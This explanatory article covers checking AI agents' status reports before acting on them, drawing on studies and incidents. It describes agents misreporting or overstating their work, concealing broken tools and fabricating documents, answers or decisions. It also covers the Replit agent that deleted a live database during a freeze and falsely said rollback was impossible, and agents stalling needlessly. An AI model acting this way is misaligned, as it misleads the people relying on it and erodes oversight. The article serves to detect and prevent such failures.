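# Checking AI agents' status reports before escalating or committing resources

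## What a status report is and which decisions rest on it

A status report is a delegate's account of what it has done on a task, what state the task is in and what remains. The delegate is the party that took on the task, and the principal is the party that assigned it and must act on the report. Either can be a person or an AI agent, which is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions through software tools. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements that involve AI: a person delegates to an agent, an agent delegates to another agent, or an agent delegates to a person. In ride-hailing and logistics, software already allocates jobs to human workers, which is close to the third arrangement.

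Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A delegate whose motives differ from the principal's may withhold information or act against the principal's intent. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though a badly specified training objective can cause similar problems. But even a well-meaning delegate may be wrong about its own work, and the principal was not there to see it.

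### The migration example

Suppose a company needs to move its customer database to a new server. A coordinating agent hands the job to a subagent, a second AI agent that works on one piece of a larger task. Hours later, the subagent reports, "Migration complete, all checks pass."

The coordinating agent is the principal here and the subagent is the delegate. A claim is one checkable statement, and the report contains two: that the migration is complete and that every check passed. The environment state is what is true on the servers, including which tables arrived, which rows they hold, and whether customers can log in. The execution record is the log of the subagent's actions and their results, whoever writes it. Unless the coordinating agent looks at the state or the record, it sees only the five-word report.

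It can do four things with them. It can switch customers over to the new server. This is a commitment, which means spending money, computing power, staff time or access based on a report. It can wake the on-call engineer, which is an escalation because it passes the matter to someone with more authority or skill. It can wait. Or it can make a state check by reading the new database directly and comparing it with the old one, instead of relying on the subagent's account.

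Suppose switching customers to a failed migration costs $20,000, checking the migration's state costs $100, and waking the engineer costs $500. These figures are invented, but their proportions are not unusual. One bad switch costs as much as 200 checks. Whether a check is worth $100 on a given night depends on how likely the report is to be false.

### Success, truth and currency

The coordinating agent needs to know whether the migration succeeded, whether the report described it accurately, and whether the report is still accurate. The answer to any one of these questions can be "no" while the answers to the other two are "yes".

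A report can be true and current even when the task fails. If three tables do not copy and the subagent reports exactly that, the principal leaves customers on the old server and loses little beyond the night's work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a study of AI agents on simulated customer-service and personal-app tasks, calls cases like this "honest failure" because the agent acknowledges that it could not do what the user asked.

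A report can be false even when the task succeeds. For example, every table may arrive intact even though the subagent never ran the checks it reports as passed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations between software developers and AI agents, describes a small real case. An agent created four new to-do files and saved them to the project, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the directory held only 10. The work itself was sound, and the wrong count matters little unless someone relies on it for a decision, such as planning the week's staffing.

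A report that was true when it was made can become out of date, even if the task succeeded. Suppose a migration is complete at two in the morning, but customers keep placing orders on the old server. By five, the new server is missing three hours of orders. A principal that relies on the two o'clock report and switches over at five loses those orders, even though the report was correct. The relevant measure is the report age, which is the time since the observation on which the report rests, not since the message arrived.

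The two can differ a good deal. In another of the cases that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was genuine, but it was for an older version of the software. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. The report was already false when it arrived, so this is not purely a case of a report going out of date, but the principal would have made the same mistake of treating evidence about an earlier state as evidence about the present one.

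Researchers use two standards to judge whether a report is true. Advani compares the agent's claims with the environment state. A report of completion is a false success when the environment state shows that the task failed. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compare the agent's final response with the transcript of its actions. By their definition, an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has overclaimed, even if its conclusions are right. Under this second standard, a report is unfaithful if it makes at least one claim that the execution record contradicts or does not support.

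The two standards usually agree, but not always. The subagent that skipped its checks and got lucky made an unfaithful report but not a false success. Suppose instead that the storage software returned "success" for every write while a full disk discarded the last thousand. The record would support the subagent's claim of completion even though the migration had failed. A principal needs the log to catch the first case and the database to catch the second. Yang and colleagues also distinguish unsupported claims from false ones, since a gap in the evidence for a claim does not by itself make the claim false.

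The principal can apply all of these tests without deciding whether the delegate meant to mislead anyone. This helps because the principal can seldom find out, and a bad switch loses $20,000 either way.

### The two directions of error

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) compare a report with the work using two scores. Actual completion, A, is 1 if the delegate completed the task as required and 0 if not. Reported completion, R, is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion and 0 if not. The report agrees with the work when A = R, which covers honest failure as well as real success. When A < R, the delegate has overstated what it did. Xu and colleagues take A from the execution record. If A is taken from the environment state instead, A < R is exactly false success.

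The reverse, A > R, is finished work that the delegate reports as unfinished or failed. Xu and colleagues leave it outside their study. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count both directions in *CodeActionBench*. They had AI agents control a simulated two-armed robot and state at the end whether they had succeeded, while a hidden program judged the physical outcome. They called a success claim on a failed attempt an "overclaim" and a failure claim on a successful one an "underclaim". Underclaims were rare in the three configurations they report in detail. There were two in 126 successful attempts, compared with 27 overclaims in 99 failed ones. They separately counted attempts that ended with no claim, mostly because the agent ran out of its allotted actions or time. A principal should not read that silence as a report of failure.

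The 0-or-1 score misses one kind of false report. A delegate that gives up on feasible work and reports it as impossible scores A = 0 and R = 0, so the scores agree even though the principal will act on the false claim that the work is impossible. Feasibility therefore needs its own score. "False failure" can refer both to finished work reported as failed and to feasible work reported as blocked.

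Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptic*, describe how the second kind arises. A simulated robot had to open a drawer. Its gripper closed short of the handle and held nothing, but the control software reported the closure as complete. When the pull failed, the AI agent writing the robot's programs wrongly concluded that something was mechanically blocking the drawer. The coordinator then closed a second task because it involved the same drawer. In another run, the researchers gave the agent a log of what the gripper had physically done, including the empty closure. The agent then attributed the failure to its own grasp, changed its approach to the handle and completed the task.

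Each direction of error leads to a different kind of bad decision. A false report of success leads to commitments that the facts don't justify, such as when the coordinating agent switches customers to a database with missing tables. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the airline's database has no record of it. The customer stops asking and the airline considers the matter closed. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings, found that for ten models between 65% and 88% of false-success reports came before the agent had made any progress on the task.

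A false report of failure leads to needless escalation and to repeated or abandoned work. If the subagent's connection drops just after the last table copies and it reports "migration failed", the coordinating agent may spend $500 waking the engineer. It may also rerun the migration over a good copy, which could be worse. Stopping to ask can be a mild form of the same error. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a test of office agents in a simulated workplace, agents working in business systems stopped to ask in 28.9% of executions. Often they mistook two same-day requests about the same account for conflicting rules, when each was a separate job they could have done.

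A false report of failure is safer than a false report of success only if somebody checks it. It tends to prompt a check, as when the engineer logs in and finds the database in good order. False success, as Advani stresses, spreads unnoticed because it doesn't look like a crash or a request for help. But false failure can go unnoticed too. In the drawer case, the coordinator accepted the diagnosis without checking it and struck another task off the list.

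### The decisions a report feeds

Yang and colleagues observe that developers use agents' reports to decide what to review, accept, merge into the shared code, deploy to users or build upon. People outside software use them to make much the same decisions. The table lists the main decisions in the migration.

| Decision | In the migration | How a false report spoils it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the work | Mark the job as done | Nobody looks for the missing tables |
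| Commit resources | Switch customers over, or delete the old database | A $20,000 loss, or a permanent one |
| Start dependent work | Have another agent prepare invoices from the new database | Missing orders become missing invoices |
| Escalate | Wake the engineer | $500 spent on a finished job |
| Retry, reassign or abandon | Run the migration again, or call it off | A good copy overwritten, or feasible work dropped |
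| Wait | Leave customers on the old server | The new copy falls further behind |
| Check | Compare the two servers | A vague report gives the check nothing definite to settle |
| Rate the delegate | Give the subagent the next migration | Confident wording earns the credit that the work should earn |

The last row matters more for AI agents than for most people, because developers train agents on such ratings. Yang and colleagues point out that if an evaluator credits a stated success without examining the records, it rewards the report rather than the work. Training on its ratings may then reinforce unsupported claims of success.

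The same five-word report can be good enough for the decision in one row and not for the decision in another. Tomašev and colleagues list criticality (how bad a failure would be), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to confirm the outcome) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo it) among the features of a task. The principal can also apply these to its own next step. Marking the job as done can be reversed in a moment. Switching customers over is easy to reverse for the first few minutes, then gets steadily harder as new orders arrive on the new server. Deleting the old database is final, so being willing to mark the job as done on the subagent's word gives the principal no reason to delete the database on it.

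### Why reports carry more weight than they did

Agents now work for longer without anyone watching. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how long its coding agent worked in each turn before handing back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the change is in the most ambitious uses rather than the typical session. Some projects run far longer. In a tutorial on scientific computing, Anthropic describes work that could take days or weeks, and cites a project in which Claude built a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions.

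No principal follows 2,000 sessions action by action, and neither does the agent. An agent that resumes the work in a fresh session doesn't remember the earlier one and relies on the records its predecessor left, such as a progress file, so a false entry can last a long time. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they sampled. They note that a claim may never be rechecked once its first reader accepts it, since the next person or agent to take up the job tends to start from the report and not from the log.

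Subagents add another layer of reporting. The programmer Simon Willison describes the usual mechanism, in which a coding agent dispatches a fresh copy of itself, with its own instructions, to explore the files and describe what it finds. This saves the first agent from filling its limited working memory with raw material, but it also means that the first agent knows the material only through the description. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If the coordinating agent in the migration now tells the head of operations that the database has moved, it is also acting as a delegate, and its report rests on five words from a subagent.

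## How status reports go wrong, and how often

Coding agents leave good evidence of their false reports because they log their commands and developers object in writing when something is wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 working sessions from 1,639 software projects and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer pushed back. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, typically by claiming success too early. These episodes don't include false reports that developers didn't notice or didn't object to.

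Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 of these misreports and kept only those in which the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. That left 395 disputed claims, which they compared with the logs of the work. They could not settle 56 of the claims from the logs, and they sorted the other 339 by what was wrong, into four categories and eleven subtypes.

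| Category | Subtype | Claims | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting observations (45) | Quantitative results | 11 | The record gives a different number or does not support the one reported |
| | Action history | 13 | The agent did not take the action, or it changed something else |
| | Check outcomes | 21 | The check did not return the reported verdict |
| Misattributing evidence (28) | Source | 3 | The information came from somewhere else |
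| | Object | 13 | The work or result belongs to a different feature, service or data set |
| | Artifact state | 12 | The work or result belongs to a different version |
| Overstating task success (235) | Completeness | 110 | A required part is missing |
| | Condition handling | 71 | The work fails under a condition that the claim covers |
| | Intermediate results as functional proof | 56 | A real step or partial check does not establish the claimed outcome |
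| Faulty technical explanations (42) | Causal explanations | 25 | The evidence does not isolate the stated cause |
| | Technical rules | 17 | The software does not behave as the report says it does |

A few claims belong to more than one subtype, so the rows add up to slightly more than 339. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims. For instance, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default made no difference.

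The 69.3% figure covers only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. Users can usually see that a feature doesn't work, but they may not notice a wrong explanation of why it broke. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones counted here.

### Two false reports with real evidence behind them

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The pull request took its changes from a contributor's copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to a new branch of the main project instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request had not changed.

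The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried again with the branch name it expected, but the pull request didn't change. It then found that it had been uploading to the wrong repository, so it uploaded the merge to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request now contained it.

The tests and the first upload had both succeeded, so a reader scanning the log for errors could easily have accepted the report. To notice the problem, the reader would have had to compare where the work went with where the user wanted it. Yang and colleagues class this as overstated completeness, because the agent had done the work but had not delivered it.

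In the "deployed and healthy" report described earlier, the agent credited an older version's health result to its new fix. This is an artifact-state error. The record did contradict the report, but the contradiction was in a version identifier, which is easy to skip next to the word "healthy".

Neither agent invented anything. If a principal had asked for proof, one could have produced 225 passing tests and the other a real health result. Asking for evidence would have helped only if the principal also asked what had been tested or checked. In the migration example, a subagent could show that two databases matched and still have compared the wrong pair.

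### How many reports contain a false claim

To estimate how common false reports are, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. They needed a random sample because cases that begin with a user's complaint cannot show how often reports are false. They took one report from each session where they could, and had 435 after removing those that were out of scope or unclear. One researcher compared each report with the records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They did not label a claim unfaithful just because there was no test.

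The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. The accuracy figures for the study's automated detector imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims used to test it was unfaithful. Unfaithful claims therefore cluster, so a principal who catches one has reason to check the rest of the report more closely.

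Yang and colleagues caution that 37.24% describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole collection. They took one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. The developers were also early adopters who worked in public and agreed to share their logs. The researchers kept reports with unresolved claims in the denominator, so the true share in the sample could be higher.

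*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) also studied SWE-chat, but its figure looks very different. It found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of sessions. One language model judged each session, and a second argued against every severe verdict. To count as severe, a false claim had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live service. In one worked example that falls short of this threshold, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" when the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The claim was unsupported, but the user could check it at a glance.

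The two figures are compatible. The 37% is relevant to a principal who needs every statement in a report to be right, and the 1.8% to one who worries only about blatant or damaging falsehoods. Neither figure is the chance that a particular "done" is false, since the unfaithful claim may concern only a minor detail.

Yang and colleagues also measured what happened after users challenged a claim. Each case took a mean of 4.29 more user messages and about 35 agent tool calls. The mean recorded time was 12.71 minutes, but the median was 5.57, and the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. This time includes the agent's responses and the commands it ran, including waits. It doesn't measure human labour, because it excludes the time users spent reading or thinking between messages. It also excludes the harm from false claims that nobody challenged, which could be much greater if someone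 based further work on them.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample of messages from other sessions. Yang and colleagues did not match the two groups by how well the work was going, so part of the difference probably comes from the broken software itself.

### How often "done" is false

Anyone who receives a report of completion needs to know the false-completion rate, the share of such reports that are false. Researchers more often publish the share of failures that agents reported as successes. The two can differ greatly, because an agent that rarely fails makes few false reports even if it reports every failure as a success.

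Advani's customer-service data consist of 9,876 runs by eight models, and a program checked whether each run left the database in the required state. He sorted the failed runs by their closing messages. In airline tasks, 45% of failures were false successes, meaning the agent said it had succeeded. The figure was 47% or 48% in retail tasks (he gives both) and 3% in telecom tasks.

Let *s* be the share of tasks the delegate completes and *f* the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports every true success as a success, then:

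false-completion rate = (1 − *s*)*f* / [(1 − *s*)*f* + *s*]

The rate is the number of false reports of completion divided by the number of all reports of completion. The table gives this rate for Advani's counts. The number of false successes in airline and retail is reconstructed from his percentages and his overall total of 616.

| Domain | Successful runs | Failed runs | False successes | Share of failures | False-completion rate |
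|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 11.2% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 11.9% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tests, roughly one in nine completion reports was false, even though agents misreported almost half of their failures.

The calculation counts every success as one the agent announced. If some successful runs ended without a clear claim, there were fewer true reports of completion and the false-completion rate was higher. Advani's method also could not classify the final messages of some failed runs (17% of failures in airline, 24% in retail and 18% in telecom), and he did not count these runs as false successes. If the agent claimed completion in all of them, the rates rise to about 15%, 17% and 2.5%.

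The share of completion reports that are false also depends on how hard the tasks are. If a delegate misreports 45% of its failures as successes, about 2% of its completion reports are false when it completes 95% of its tasks, 11% when it completes 78%, as the airline agents did, and 31% when it completes half. A principal who moves a trusted delegate to harder work should expect a larger share of false completion reports, even if the delegate is no more likely to misreport a given failure.

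In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Agents may report more accurately when someone else can check, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis for further tests. Telecom was the only such domain, it had just 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in other ways.

Part of the gap arises because telecom agents failed in only 11% of runs, half as often as the others. If they had misreported 45% of those failures, their false-completion rate would have been about 5%. The actual rate was 0.4% because they also rarely reported a failure as a success, and this is the part of the gap that independent checking might explain.

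The averages combine models with very different rates. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, without confirmation that it had.

The rate was higher still in his second set of data, from a test of personal-app tasks called AppWorld. Agents there recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished, and 75.8% of the failed runs carried a "success" entry. Because this is a share of failed runs, it does not mean that three in four reports of completion were false. Advani left out agents that always recorded success, as well as runs that ended with no entry, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

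### Reports from agents whose tools are disabled

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) caused failures deliberately, whereas the studies above examined failures that arose on their own. The researchers gave agents 200 tasks that could not be completed as instructed, because a tool was broken or the information did not exist, and checked whether the final answer mentioned the problem. The instructions did not encourage the agents to hide anything.

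| Obstacle | What the researchers counted | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool disabled | Failure not mentioned | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File does not contain the answer | Gap not mentioned | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File unreadable, with a similarly named file beside it | Answer taken from the other file without disclosure | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| No tool for downloading a document | Failed download not mentioned | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
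| Document to download does not exist | Failed download not mentioned | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. This happened in 22% of tasks with no download tool and 45% of tasks where the document did not exist. These figures exclude files that carried any hint that they were synthetic. In one log, the agent searched for a drug's dose, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific number with a plausible justification.

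Guo and colleagues call this "agentic upward deception", after the human habit of hiding bad news from superiors. Their definition doesn't require intent, and it amounts to the case that Xu and colleagues write as A < R.

These percentages measure how often an agent did not report an obstacle it had met. The rates for ordinary work would be different, because most tasks there are possible and most tools function. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

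The researchers then varied the instructions for three of the models. Many of the tasks had required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement cut the share of failures that went unmentioned from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for the third. An agent that can only pick an option from a list has nowhere to report that the file would not open. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but the three models still did not mention between 25% and 50% of the problems.

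*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a similar failure in real use. A planning agent was supposed to interview a user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty response to all sixteen calls. The agent recorded a specific choice each time and saved a file of decisions that the user had never made. When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted to inventing them. If the user hadn't asked, the other agents would have treated the file as settled instructions.

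### What users notice

Outside logged coding sessions, most of the evidence comes from what users choose to share. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a task in ways their users had not expected. In 10.3% of these accounts, an agent misreported what it had done. Wider misrepresentation, including false statements about the agent's tools, surroundings or sources, made up 17.3%.

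These are shares of complaints, and people complain about the failures they notice and think worth reporting. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, they found almost no correlation between how often the users had met each type of failure and how common it was on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03). The posts are better evidence of which kinds of failure occur than of how often they occur.

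Participants in the survey read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 types of failure, they tended to expect the more serious ones to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Misreported actions were among the types they judged both serious and hard to catch. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they were judging scenarios, so the ratings are evidence about expectations rather than actual detection.

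Participants were much less worried about agents that wrongly described their own tools, rating this problem 1.83 out of 5 for severity. In a typical complaint, an agent said it could not send email when it had a working connection to the user's account. The user loses a little time in that case, but a false claim of inability can do far more harm when it concerns something the user cannot replace.

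### The Replit case

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, which offers tools for building software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it. In a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

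This report of failure was partly true. The agent had deleted the data, and admitting it made the agent look candid. But its claim that nothing could be done was false, and Lemkin's next decision depended on that claim. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore, or spent days rebuilding it. As with the robot's "blocked" drawer, the agent reported feasible work as impossible.

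The account of the rollback claim comes from Lemkin. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced safeguards, including separate development and live databases and improvements to rollback. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. He later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claims about the database.

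### Why agents misreport

The agent's own explanation is weak evidence about the cause. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but that is another unverified claim from the same source. Outside observers also have trouble identifying causes. Two researchers in Tang and colleagues' study independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes and agreed on 65%. "Cannot determine" made up 48.17% of the cause labels assigned to misreports.

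Many of the documented cases involve **misread evidence**. One agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and filtered the output to a single line, which listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean," but the line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. Another agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated connection and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

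In both cases the agent had a real observation and drew too large a conclusion from it. The subtypes that describe this error most directly are misreported check outcomes, misattributed evidence and intermediate results treated as proof. Together they account for 27% to 31% of the claims Yang and colleagues studied, depending on how many claims fall under more than one subtype. The subtypes describe what is wrong with a claim, not how the agent came to make it, so the record would look the same whether the agent misunderstood a test result or never considered whether the test was sufficient.

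**Blocked tools** are the trigger for false reports with the strongest experimental support. Guo and colleagues created the obstacles themselves, so they knew what had gone wrong in every run. They suggest that agents treat a brief message such as "file not found" as a minor setback and make up something plausible to replace what is missing. The same models disclosed more failures when the instructions left room in the answer to do so, which supports part of this account. The experiment cannot show how many false reports in ordinary work begin with a blocked tool.

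**Lost context** has much less evidence behind it. A long task can exceed what the model can attend to at once, and an agent might then report on a requirement or result it no longer has in view. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all their episodes to lost context, but that figure may be too low. Their method shortened long agent messages before analysis, and it relied on a language model whose labels for causes matched the experts' 72% of the time. Most of the sessions were also short, with a median of three to five user messages, whereas lost context should matter most in work that runs for days.

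**Training that rewards claimed completion** could explain why so many errors overstate success. Training can reward such claims when graders credit a confident "done" without checking the work. Yang and colleagues point to a related example in which a model called Qwen-AgentWorld, trained to predict what a tool would return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an automated judge went up, but its accuracy did not. This shows that training can have this effect, though in a simulator rather than in an agent reporting on its own work.

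Tang and colleagues offer the same explanation for a trend in their data. Between February 2025 and April 2026, faulty code became a smaller share of the problems that developers raised, and misreporting became a larger one. They suggest that training may reward working code more than accurate reporting because code is easier to test. The trend gives this only modest support. The overall rate of problems fell during the period, so misreporting could grow as a share without becoming more frequent. When the researchers separated code-editor sessions from command-line sessions, misreporting rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

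In the disabled-tool experiments, GPT-5 disclosed every failed download when the document did not exist. Guo and colleagues think this is likely because OpenAI had trained the model specifically to be less deceptive. Yet GPT-5 left the failure out in 72.5% of tasks where the download tool was missing, and in 62.5% of tasks where it could not read the file. If the training did lead to the disclosures, its effect did not carry over to these closely related tasks. A principal therefore cannot assume that a delegate that reliably reports one kind of failure will report another.

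## Setting the form of the report before the work starts

"Migration complete, all checks pass" is hard to check because the coordinating agent and the subagent never agreed on what "complete" meant or which checks to run. They can settle both before the work starts. The coordinating agent defines "done" as a condition that someone other than the subagent can test, then splits the task until every part has its own test. It then decides which statuses the subagent may report, and finally which fields each report must contain.

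### Defining "done" and splitting the task

The instruction "Move the customer database to the new server" doesn't include a test for whether the job is done. A testable version might be "The new server holds every row the old one held when orders stopped, a test customer can log in and place an order, and the invoice run gives the same totals on both servers." An engineer who had never dealt with the subagent could check whether each condition is met.

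The invoice test is meant to catch damage to something that already worked. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate platforms on which people's agents do work for outside clients. One risk it describes is that a client receives working code and cannot tell that the code has broken an existing function. A definition of "done" should therefore cover what must stay the same as well as what must change.

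Tomašev and colleagues call the splitting step "contract-first decomposition". Under this rule, a principal delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the principal keeps dividing the task until each piece can be checked with an available test. For software, that could be a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code.

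In the migration, a row-by-row comparison tests whether the tables were copied correctly, and a trial login tests whether the login service was reconnected. "Make sure the new server is fast enough" can't be tested until the principal supplies a number, such as answering 95% of requests within 300 milliseconds at yesterday's peak load. If the job includes tidying customer notes, no program can settle whether a note is tidy. Tomašev and colleagues expect subjective tasks, such as designing a logo, to need a person's feedback over several rounds. For such work, the closest thing to a test is a named person's approval of a sample.

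When a job is split, every part can pass its test while the whole fails, as happened with the pull request. The principal should therefore also keep a test for the whole job.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that the two sides agree in advance on how often the delegate reports progress and whether the principal or a third party may inspect the data directly. They want the agreement to protect the delegate too, including a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. Such protection matters for honest reporting, because a delegate that discovers halfway through that it cannot meet a test needs some option besides failing and pretending. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an AI delegate may be reluctant to challenge an instruction, so a principal would do well to ask for objections to the tests before work begins.

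All of this takes effort, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks can skip it. Renaming a file, for example, doesn't need a contract. Their framework and the one Li and colleagues built on it are both proposals, and neither includes an experiment showing that contract-first decomposition reduces false reports.

### Fixing the statuses

The delegate needs few statuses, but each should call for a different response from the principal. "Blocked" means the delegate could continue if someone supplied a missing item. "Failed" means it tried and did not meet the test, so another attempt might work. "Impossible" means no attempt could work. The principal may abandon the job because of that claim, so it needs evidence, as "complete" does. Replit's agent gave no evidence when it told Lemkin that a rollback could not work. The list also needs "working" and "cancelled",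 and every status needs an expiry time.

The principal should record the result of its own verification in a field separate from the subagent's reported status, with values such as "unchecked", "passed" and "not passed". Only the principal or an independent checker should be able to change this field. With a single shared field, "complete" could mean either that the subagent reported finishing or that someone checked the work. If the subagent reports "complete" and the comparison then finds three missing tables, having two fields also keeps both facts on record, and the principal can use them when it next chooses a delegate.

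### Fixing the fields

Yang and colleagues say that evidence supports a claim only if it matches the claim's object, conditions and state. A test may pass on the wrong copy of a file, under easier conditions than users will meet, or on a version that has since changed. A report form can require the delegate to record what it checked, under what conditions and in what state.

Each entry should begin with a single claim, in the same words as the test it reports on. "All checks pass" is too vague because it doesn't list the checks. The entry should then identify the exact server, file or software build the delegate worked on, including its version. In the "deployed and healthy" report, a version number beside the health result would have exposed the mismatch.

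The next field records the conditions tested. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to fix missing-table errors in a database. It added code to create the tables and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. With this field, the agent would have had to name a restart after which the tables existed or leave it blank.

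The pointer to evidence gives the location of the output that supports the claim, preferably in a log that the delegate did not write. In work on the safety of coding agents cited by Yang and colleagues, Hasan and Biswas recommend tying status reports to command logs, file changes and checks of the system's state. The principal must also have permission to open the output. Logs from a customer database may contain names and addresses, and for such cases Tomašev and colleagues suggest a trusted service that confirms progress from anonymised data.

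The time of observation is when the delegate looked, which may be well before it wrote the report. "Unverified" should list every part of the definition of "done" that has no result yet. "Needs" should state what the delegate needs from someone else, specifically enough to act on, such as "read access to the invoice archive" rather than "access problem".

### The migration report, rewritten

Suppose the subagent had sent this report at two in the morning instead of its five words. The details are invented.

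| Field | Copying the tables | Customer login |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The new server holds every row that the old one held at 1:40 | A customer can log in through the new server |
| Artifact and version | Customer database, copy 3, on the new server | Login service, build 52, connected to copy 3 |
| Conditions tested | Row-by-row comparison of all 212 tables | One test account, with no other traffic |
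| Evidence | Comparison log, run 3 | Login test log, run 1 |
| Time of observation | 1:40 | 1:52 |
| Unverified | Orders placed after 1:40; invoice totals | Placing an order; many customers at once |
| Needs | Permission to pause orders for ten minutes | Nothing |

The status at the top is "blocked", not "complete", because customers are still placing orders on the old server and the subagent cannot copy the last of them until someone lets it pause ordering. The original message could have honestly described the same night's work, if the subagent used "migration" to mean the copying and "all checks" to mean the comparison and the login. But a coordinating agent that trusted it would have switched customers over and lost the orders placed since 1:40. With the longer report, the coordinating agent can see that the next step is to pause ordering for ten minutes.

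### Task states in two current protocols

Many agents already exchange statuses in a standard form. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and its Tasks extension covers long-running tool calls. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an A2A client can see a description of the other agent, a task number, the states the task passes through, and any messages and output the agent sends, but not the agent's tools, memory or plan.

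The table compares the A2A states defined in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* with those in the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*.

| Situation | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Received but not started | SUBMITTED | No separate state |
| In progress | WORKING | working |
| Needs information | INPUT_REQUIRED | input_required |
| Needs a login or permission | AUTH_REQUIRED | No separate state |
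| Reported as successful | COMPLETED | completed |
| The tool ran and returned an error | FAILED | completed, with an error flag in the result |
| The request itself broke down | FAILED | failed |
| The agent declined the task | REJECTED | No separate state |
| Cancelled | CANCELED | cancelled |
| State unknown | UNSPECIFIED | No separate state |
| Verified by the principal | No such state | No such state |

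Neither protocol separates "reported complete" from "verified complete". In A2A, the delegate's own software sets the state. Ghumare's sample server, a teaching example, runs the agent, attaches whatever it returns and immediately marks the task COMPLETED with the message "Done!". A real server could run tests first, but the client would still see the same COMPLETED state. That state is also final. A client that later finds a fault cannot reopen the task and has to create a new one, so it must record the failed verification somewhere else.

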